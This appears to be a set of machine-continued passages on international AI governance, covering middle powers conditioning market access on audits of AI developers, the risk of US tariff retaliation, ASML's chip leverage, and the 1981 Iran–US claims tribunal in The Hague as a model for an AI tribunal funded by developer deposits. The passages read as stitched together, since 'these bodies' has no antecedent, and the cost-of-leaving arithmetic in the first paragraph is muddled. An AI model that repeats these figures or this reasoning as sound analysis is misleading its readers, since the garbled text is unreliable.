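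This worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money. Suppose a developer had $40 billion in annual sales, a quarter of it in countries that belonged to the group. It would probably accept a $20 million audit to protect $10 billion of sales. But if the auditors demanded changes that would cost it $15 billion worldwide, it would do better to leave those countries. If the group accounted for only 2% of its sales, the developer would lose $800 million by leaving.

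Middle powers might also face retaliation. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Some middle powers have other leverage. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. But cutting off supplies would hurt their own companies too. Conditions on market access wouldn't protect them from a model that a developer sold only elsewhere or used only internally.

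Any of these bodies would need a way to appoint people whom rival countries could accept. Iran and the United States did this in 1981, soon after the hostage crisis, by setting up a tribunal in The Hague to settle claims between them. Each country appointed three of the nine members. Those six were to choose the other three from other countries, and an outside authority would appoint the three if the six couldn't agree. The tribunal has dealt with nearly 4,000 claims. American winners could count on payment because the agreement had set aside $1 billion of Iranian money for their awards. An AI tribunal could ask each developer for a similar deposit, so that a government that disliked a ruling couldn't refuse to pay.
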